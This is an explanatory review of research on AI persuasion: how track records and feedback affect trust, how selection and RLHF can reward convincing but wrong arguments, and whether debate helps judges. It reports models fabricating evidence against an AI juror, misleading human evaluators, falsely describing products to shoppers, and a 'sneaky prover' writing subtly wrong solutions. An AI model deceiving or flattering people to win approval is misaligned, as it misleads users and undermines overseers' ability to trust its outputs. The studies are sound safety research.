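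A persuader's track record affected listeners more when the persuader was a machine than when it was a person. In the fourth experiment, where every listener got feedback, GPT-5 won 90% of final conversations when it had always been right before and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human persuaders won 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently. Alternatively, the human persuaders may have explained their right answers too poorly to get credit for them.

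### Is it foolish to keep listening?

Someone who starts out with high trust needs a lot of evidence to lose it, so the 61% in the first experiment may not show a failure to learn, even though those students knew that the adviser had been wrong four times in a row. If a person has seen AI systems answer ten questions and get nine right, four more wrong answers bring the total to nine out of fourteen, or 64%. On a two-choice question that the person can't answer, following a source that is right 64% of the time is still better than guessing.

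The students' ratings don't fit this explanation well. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave the adviser that was never right 5.6 for how often it had said something wrong and 2.5 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. They seem to have doubted the adviser in general but still found its latest argument convincing.

Students also learned from feedback that the adviser was wrong, but not why. Someone had told the never-right adviser to argue for wrong answers, but students rated this explanation (5.9) about as likely as the adviser having made errors (5.7). Jones and colleagues worry that when a machine is working against people, they may attribute its falsehoods to carelessness and take too few precautions.

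### Resisting a falsehood without distrusting its source

Students without feedback resisted some falsehoods. In the opening conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser won 83% of its disagreements with students, compared with 53% for the never-right adviser. Afterwards, students estimated that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often. Yet the two advisers were equally persuasive on the last question.

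Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The design also gave them little to go on. Someone without feedback can still compare the adviser's answers with their own. If the person is right a share q of the time, the adviser is right a share r of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then on two-choice questions

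chance of agreeing = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

On questions with two possible answers, people who are right half the time will agree with any adviser on about half of the questions, however accurate it is, so they can't judge the adviser by how often it agrees with them. The students were in this position in the opening conversations, where half of their own answers were right. Someone who is right 90% of the time would agree with a perfect adviser on 90% of questions and with one that is always wrong on 10%. People can therefore judge a machine for themselves on subjects they know well, which are also the subjects where they least need its help.

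In some older studies, people did learn without feedback how reliable an adviser was. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people estimated the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it. A wrong answer to a two-choice question doesn't reveal an adviser's ignorance in this way, and a fluent explanation can make the answer look sensible.

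### Growing resistance during a quiz

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people became more resistant to the language models' persuasion over the ten questions, even though they learned the correct answers only at the end. The table shows the average change in the persuasion rate from one question to the next, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
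| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 | −1.58 |
| DeepSeek v3 | −0.43 | −1.29 |
| Human | +0.24 | −0.03 |

The declines are clearly distinguishable from chance only when models argue for falsehoods. When Claude does so, the decline is about 14 points from the first question to the tenth.

If people had just stopped listening to Claude, the effects of its true and false arguments should have shrunk by about the same amount, because the true ones had raised accuracy by 12 points and the false ones had lowered it by 15. The effect of the false arguments shrank faster, which suggests that people were getting better at telling the two apart. When a coin toss decides which side Claude argues, these rates imply that accuracy rises by about half a point per question, or 5 points over the whole quiz.

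Liu and colleagues also compared persuasion rates before and after a quiz taker apparently spotted a falsehood. They counted a falsehood as spotted when the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Claude's persuasion rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek's fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. Some of this drop may come from the comparison itself, because the questions before someone first spots a falsehood can't include any they spotted. But that would also apply to human persuaders, whose rate hardly changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

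People may also have grown tired of the models' style. The researchers had another language model count repetitive features of phrasing, and it found an average of 5.3 in Claude's messages to a quiz taker, compared with 3.1 in a human persuader's. But irritation should have weakened true arguments too, so it can't easily explain why the false ones weakened so much faster.

The quiz takers' knowledge is probably the main reason they learned and the students did not. People working alone got 70% of the quiz right and knew some of the answers for certain, so a single confident argument that "Orchard" wrote *1984* is enough to show them that a persuader can't be trusted. The quiz takers also heard both true and false arguments from the same source and could compare them, whereas a student whose adviser was never right heard only false ones.

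The experiments also differed in other ways. Quiz takers could win a bonus for accuracy, answered twice as many questions, and spent at least two minutes on each, while conversations in the students' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Neither team varied these features separately, so it is unclear how much each matters.

### Payment and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The rest got neither payment for accuracy nor feedback. The first two rows of the table cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat.

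| Measure | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the assistant when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the assistant's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |

When people received payment and feedback, they rejected the assistant's wrong answers twice as often and followed its right ones slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers.

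Payment and feedback seem to have improved accuracy more by making people think harder about the puzzles than by helping them judge the assistant. Accuracy rose most, by 22 points, when people worked alone. Without payment and feedback, people were 38 points more accurate when the assistant was right than when it was wrong, and with them the gap was still about 36 points.

Because participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Comparing the groups on the first puzzle alone could give a rough idea, since payment could already affect people's effort then but feedback could not.

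People's confidence in their answers was a poor guide to whether the assistant had misled them. It averaged 82% with the assistant available and 78% without it, and was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong.

### Certainty, flattery and length

Without feedback, people have to judge a machine partly by how it writes. Liu and colleagues counted words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", in persuaders' messages. Claude used these words more than people did, and persuaders who used them more often were more successful. In a statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 8-point lead over human persuaders. Human persuaders used hedges such as "maybe" about 40% more often than the models did, but hedging was not clearly linked to success.

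This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned quiz takers to persuaders at random but the persuaders chose their own words. A persuader may write "absolutely" because the quiz taker has just agreed. DeepSeek used the listed words more often than Claude but was less persuasive. The list also leaves out "definitely", which Claude used in all three of its messages in a published conversation about where New Zealand is.

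The same caution applies to flattery in the conversations recorded by Jones and colleagues. After the researchers allowed for what the person had written first, a model's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when its first message contained flattery, which would raise a 70% chance of success to 85%. But GPT-5 was still very persuasive, although it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

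Another of their results shows how such correlations can mislead. Models were less successful when they acknowledged the person's view with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that". A model is more likely to write such a phrase to someone who is already resisting, so the courtesy itself probably didn't make the models less successful.

Experiments that deliberately change the wording give better evidence about cause. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

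In the canoe puzzle, a model with only 60% confidence in "down" would then report that, instead of sounding as certain as it does about simple arithmetic. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It also doesn't protect against a model that is trying to mislead, which can express whatever level of confidence suits its purpose.

### Arguing back

People may also miss chances to test a machine because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's view, but the researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant.

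People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the model persuaded them more. In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said this was because it had no real opinions or its position was fixed. Since the researchers controlled what people believed about their partner, that belief must have caused the difference in persuasion. It is less certain that the belief had this effect by making people argue less, because the researchers did not control how much people argued.

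If people also argue less with an AI about reasoning problems, they lose one of their best ways to expose a false argument. For example, if someone never asks what happened to the sourdough on day 6, nothing prompts the model to retract its argument.

These studies suggest that labelling a machine as an AI could make people easier to persuade, but other evidence suggests that a label makes little difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, about half of the people with a human persuader thought they had an AI, and they followed the persuader's answers about as often as the others did. However, those people formed their own beliefs about their partner, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with randomly assigned labels would provide.

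### Who resists

Jones and colleagues found that students who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were harder to persuade. The persuasion rate fell by about 4 points for each standard deviation increase in this trait. After correction for the number of traits tested, the evidence is borderline for the persuasion rate (p = 0.054) and stronger for the shift in confidence (p = 0.009). The researchers suggest that resisting a fluent argument full of information takes effort that some people are less willing to make.

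Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not have the same protection. They gave more correct answers to begin with but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result suggests that a course or two is not enough to make people harder to persuade, but it doesn't show that a physicist would give up the right answer about the canoe.

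Shaw and Nave report that people were more likely to adopt the assistant's answers if they trusted AI more or had a lower need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed thinking less. Trust was the more consistent predictor. In the second experiment, it predicted both opening the chat and following the advice, while the evidence was unclear on whether need for cognition predicted either.

These traits all seem to matter much less than feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition would be about 8 points harder to persuade than someone one standard deviation below. With feedback, the difference between an always-right and a never-right adviser was 46 points.

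### What a warning would have to do

A general warning is evidently not enough to protect people. Jones et al. and Liu et al. warned participants that they might get bad advice, and false arguments still persuaded many of them. The warnings may have done some good, but neither team had a group that talked to a persuader without being warned.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. Suppose a warning had halved both the gain from Claude's true arguments in the quiz and the loss from its false ones. Consulting Claude would still have broken even if it was right 55% of the time. Such a warning would help people whose machine is right less often than that but harm everyone else. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the warning would cut the benefit of consulting it from about 9.5 points to 4.7.

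A warning or training lowers break-even reliability only if it reduces the persuasiveness of false arguments proportionally more than that of true ones. A trial that tests people only on false arguments can't show whether it does, because people who had learned to reject everything the machine said would get a perfect score.

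## What happens when a machine is optimised to persuade?

Most of the models in the experiments so far were told to persuade but hadn't been trained to do it well. Training or selecting a model for persuasion usually makes it more persuasive, and often makes its claims less accurate. Whether accuracy falls depends on how often the arguments listeners find most convincing are also correct.

### Choosing the most convincing argument

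Suppose a machine writes several arguments about a puzzle, and a selector picks the one that looks most convincing without knowing the correct answer. How convincing an argument looks depends partly on whether it is correct, because some errors are easy to see, and partly on its surface appeal, such as confident wording or an impressive statistic. Imagine that 100 typical arguments divide up like this:

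| How convincing the argument looks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not very | 10 | 30 |
| Fairly | 39 | 15 |
| Extremely | 1 | 5 |

Correct arguments look more convincing than wrong ones on average. But wrong arguments are more common among both the least and the most convincing, because many have a visible flaw, while a few use invented evidence that a truthful argument can't match.

The next table shows how often the selector picks a correct argument. In the last column, the selector can check arguments well enough to detect the five extremely convincing wrong ones, and it ranks them with the least convincing.

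| Arguments to choose from | Chosen argument is correct | Chosen argument is correct, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 71% |
| 12 | 43% | 75% |
| 50 | 19% | 83% |

When the selector has four arguments to choose from, it mostly avoids those with visible flaws, so it picks correct arguments more often. With fifty, there is a 95% chance that at least one looks extremely convincing, and five out of six such arguments are wrong. Stronger selection then makes the chosen argument more appealing on the surface but less likely to be correct.

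Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait. If a selector picks the highest-scoring of N answers, each answer gets a weight of

U^(N − 1)

where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than it does. Selection makes a trait more common if answers with the trait have a higher average weight than answers without it. When N is 12, an answer that outscores 95% of the others has a weight of about 0.57, and one that outscores half of them has a weight of about 0.0005. The ordinary answers barely count, so it matters little that the correct ones among them are better.

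Selection still favours correct arguments if they are overrepresented at the very top of the ranking. This happens when listeners can check arguments, as in the last column of the table, or when surface appeal follows the same bell curve for correct and wrong arguments and correctness simply adds to it. Selection also does little harm if the model hardly ever writes a wrong argument, because there are then few to select.

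### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a selector of this kind on real people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group. They also had a language model check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were reasonable.

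The researchers built the selector by training a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the selector sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers also trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows the effects of both methods on open models and compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

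| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The selector's gain was substantial compared with the 7.3 points by which the open models moved people without it, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Imitation made the models more accurate without clearly making them more persuasive. The selector helped less with models that their developers had already trained extensively, adding about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would give the selector less to choose from.

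Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when the newer GPT-4o followed it, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Giving models personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

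Falsehoods may be a by-product of persuasion in these experiments. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but for a given number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive. A model producing 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

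Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points. Such a model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average condition. Listeners would hear more than three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

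These results are only indirect evidence about reasoning items. A political position has no answer key, so the researchers could score the models' claims but not whether people moved towards the truth. Political arguments also depend on facts that people can't verify by thinking. Listing twenty facts about hospital waiting times may strengthen a case for higher health spending, but more facts about canoes wouldn't help someone who had already followed the one about weight and volume. On a puzzle with a short, checkable solution, a selector trained on people's reactions might well favour the correct argument.

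### Training against an artificial juror

A selector can only choose among the replies a model writes, whereas training changes the replies themselves. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, and kept another 100 for testing. The prosecutor had to rely on a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. After three rounds of argument, another language model acted as a juror and gave a probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from how far this probability moved.

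When the juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, training raised the average shift in that estimate from 49 to 86 points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. The trained models invented more than six things per case, up from about one. They also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

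Some honest methods, including logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts. Wei and colleagues point out that the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could reinforce whichever were easiest to find.

The prosecutors' later fabrications were easier to recognise than their earlier ones, but training made the prosecutors themselves worse at recognising them. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications were deliberate and others came from confusion. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples to imitate, and penalties for dishonesty.

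All the listeners were language models, so the experiment shows how training changes a persuader but not whether people would believe its arguments. The juror model also counted the pieces of invented evidence, so it could recognise them when asked to look. A human juror could probably do the same by comparing each claim with the list.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train models by rewarding outputs that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can reward persuasion, though developers rarely intend it to.

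*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with automatic rewards designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge work from before and after training. These people had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

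| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, which many faulty programs passed. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's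 first test.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training caused much of this effect. By their estimate, the code cut so much from the passages that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The models that supplied the rewards were never given the passages. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

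They then repeated one of the two question-answering set-ups with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little.

The repeat covered only one of the three set-ups in the table, and human evaluators did not judge the new model's answers. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, because about a third of its task descriptions were cut short.

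Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortened texts are common in training, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That situation is realistic, but their paper presented the training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

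Both sets of results are compatible with the selection model. Training rewards answers for being appealing when the source of the reward can't check them and the model can't find the right one, but being right can be the easiest way to earn approval when both have the information they need. The judgements Wen and colleagues collected still show that their models misled real people, but they can't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

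### Asking for a rating after the outcome

People may give better feedback if they can see what happened after they took the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper. A purchase without the feature the shopper needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

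When shoppers rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the average score to below zero. One trained chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the very high resolution they wanted. Liang and colleagues then showed shoppers a simulated outcome of their purchase before asking for the rating, and training raised both satisfaction and the score. The researchers report that human participants also got better outcomes from chatbots trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

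Rating in hindsight helps because a chatbot can inflate a customer's expectations but can't change which features a television has. For the canoe puzzle, raters would put the rock in the pool and watch the water level before rating the argument. This works when the outcome appears soon or is easy to simulate, but many questions that people find hard to check meet neither condition.

### Training for solutions that people can check

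Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not reward persuasion, but it can produce arguments that nobody can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only when its final answer was right. The model became much more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions that solved each problem in several ways, and these eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

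To keep solutions checkable, the researchers trained models in three roles:

- The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The sneaky prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The two provers are one model with different instructions. In each round, the researchers train a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then train the provers against it. The sneaky prover finds wrong solutions that look convincing, and the next verifier learns to reject them. In the selection model, each round lowers the ranking of some of the extremely convincing wrong arguments.

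Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training had used only an artificial verifier. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors were increasingly subtle. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The same method can therefore make a model better at explaining or better at deceiving, depending on which role someone uses.

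Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers, because researchers have to label which solutions are correct to train the verifier.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They propose using two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions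 were 56.9% accurate, while a single prover trained on both goals was 22.3% accurate.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that part of the tax may have arisen because the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. If so, the tax may be smaller for today's models, many of which reason at length before they answer. The argument a person reads would then differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but the person could still use that argument to check the answer.

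### Machines against expert persuaders

Experiments comparing machines with skilled people suggest that much of surface appeal comes from sheer quantity, although the selection model treats it as a single quality. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several groups of people, all trying to change British adults' views on ten policy issues by text. One group was made up of the best amateurs from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The table compares each group's effect with that of a neutral conversation.

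| Persuader | Change in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected amateurs | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, a rise that could be due to chance.

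The AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters once the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI had written 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Since length and speed changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

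Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship (r = 0.05) with the listener's feeling that their partner had lied. These results fit the earlier experiments on political issues. Confident language looks less important here than it did in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, since the AI used fewer words of extreme certainty than people did.

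The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation, so it can't prove that extra claims cause persuasion. A long list of facts may persuade because one of them happens to appeal to a particular listener, or because the length of the list makes the case look strong. If so, a long list could also mislead people about a puzzle.

AI also changed behaviour. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

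### Persuasion outside experiments

These experiments paid people to sit through a conversation, which nobody does in an election campaign. Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The total is only a quarter to a half lower, even though the AI itself costs almost nothing to run.

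Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that how many people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and that conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes are hard to arrange outside paid studies. Their September 2026 follow-up found that after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

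They also give reasons not to dismiss the results. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and campaigns already use AI in two-way text conversations. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen an effect that fades after one.

A lasting change of a point or two would also be hard to detect outside an experiment, where there is no control group. So the lack of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none, although it counts against very large ones.

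There is some evidence that the mechanism operates outside the laboratory. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment by Wen's team, but they also say that optimising for users' feedback has led real products to mislead people. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attribute changes in a deployed model's behaviour to giving too much weight to users' short-term preferences.

The objection about attention is also weaker when people bring the question to a machine themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the pool's water level rises or falls is already waiting for the argument, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people to make its case.

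## Does hearing both sides favour the truth?

People usually judge more accurately after two machines argue for opposite answers than after one machine argues for a randomly chosen answer. Most of the difference arises because a single machine talks many people out of right answers, and an opposing machine prevents some of that. The benefit is less certain when the alternative is to consult a machine that is usually right, or when a false argument is too long for anyone to find its flaw.

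### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Someone who hears only the argument that the pool's level goes up has to notice without help that the argument leaves out the canoe. A second machine arguing for "down" can ask what happens to the canoe once the rock is gone. The first machine then has to either admit that the canoe rises or deny that boats float higher when they carry less weight, which most people know.

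Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in these debates. The researchers say that only experiments can show whether this is true for a particular kind of question and judge.

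In a small version of one of their examples, a debater says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The opponent asks for a separate count for each half of the range, challenges the half where the count is wrong, and repeats this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Liar's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
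| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The liar now has to maintain that 51 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 3 × 17. The liar could have put the extra prime elsewhere in the range but couldn't leave it out, because the counts for the two halves must add up to the total. The judge only has to add small numbers and test whether one number is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, the same method takes 20 splits.

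Irving and colleagues also give a general result. A judge who can only check proposed solutions can settle problems like the maze with a drawn route, which belong to a class called NP. If two perfect debaters can exchange as many statements as they need, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The result also assumes that the judge applies the rules reliably. One of their worries is that people may reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion.

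Their own experiment used a small image-recognition model as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other a false one. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the second debater did not have to name its false digit in advance, because it could change which digit it supported to fit the pixels already shown.

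### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole passage, then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people again did about as well with the arguments as without them.

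Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters, most of whom were people, could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and the judge could ask them questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single persuader argued for the wrong answer half the time. Longer debates, questions from the judge and more practised debaters may all have helped, but comparing this study with the earlier experiments can't separate their effects.

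Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for people who had only the question.

The hidden text probably explains much of these gains. A debater can misinterpret a story but can't invent a quotation from it, so quotations play the same role as the pixels in the digit experiment. If one debater quotes a misleading line, the other can quote the line that follows it. The judge then learns facts about the story as well as hearing arguments.

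Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage comes from debaters finding evidence. They also describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate helped language-model judges little or not at all when they could see all the information.

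This matters for reasoning items because they have no hidden text. Someone solving the canoe puzzle already has the whole question, so an opponent can help only by pointing out a consideration the person has missed or a step that doesn't follow.

### How stronger persuaders affect each set-up

Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with model consultants that were more persuasive and became less accurate, but judges became more accurate when the models on both sides of a debate were more persuasive.

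The fall in consultancy follows from how the set-up works. Let w be the share of cases in which the judge accepts a true answer from the consultant, and v the share in which the judge accepts a false one. If the consultant is equally likely to defend either, then

accuracy after consultancy = ½ × [w + (1 − v)]

With w at 90% and v at 40%, the judge is right 75% of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises w to 98% and v to 70%, accuracy falls to 64%, because v had more room to rise.

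Accuracy in debate is the share of debates that the truthful side wins. If both debaters become more eloquent, the effects should partly cancel out, leaving any advantage that comes from defending the truth. A more skilled debater may also be better at exposing a lie. But greater skill could help liars more than it helps their opponents.

The formula also shows that consultancy is an easy standard to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. The machines people consult in daily life are usually right much more often.

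### When the machine is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic situation. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People could question a language model, which the researchers told them was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had correctly answered three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's argument for each of the two answers before they questioned it.

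People were about 55% accurate before getting any help. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were 73% accurate and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. People would have been 75% accurate if they had always accepted the model's direct answer.

Reading both arguments did help people on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although this analysis was unplanned. These readers were also less swayed by the model overall. The odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled during the experiment, while the odds given by people who had not read both arguments rose about fivefold.

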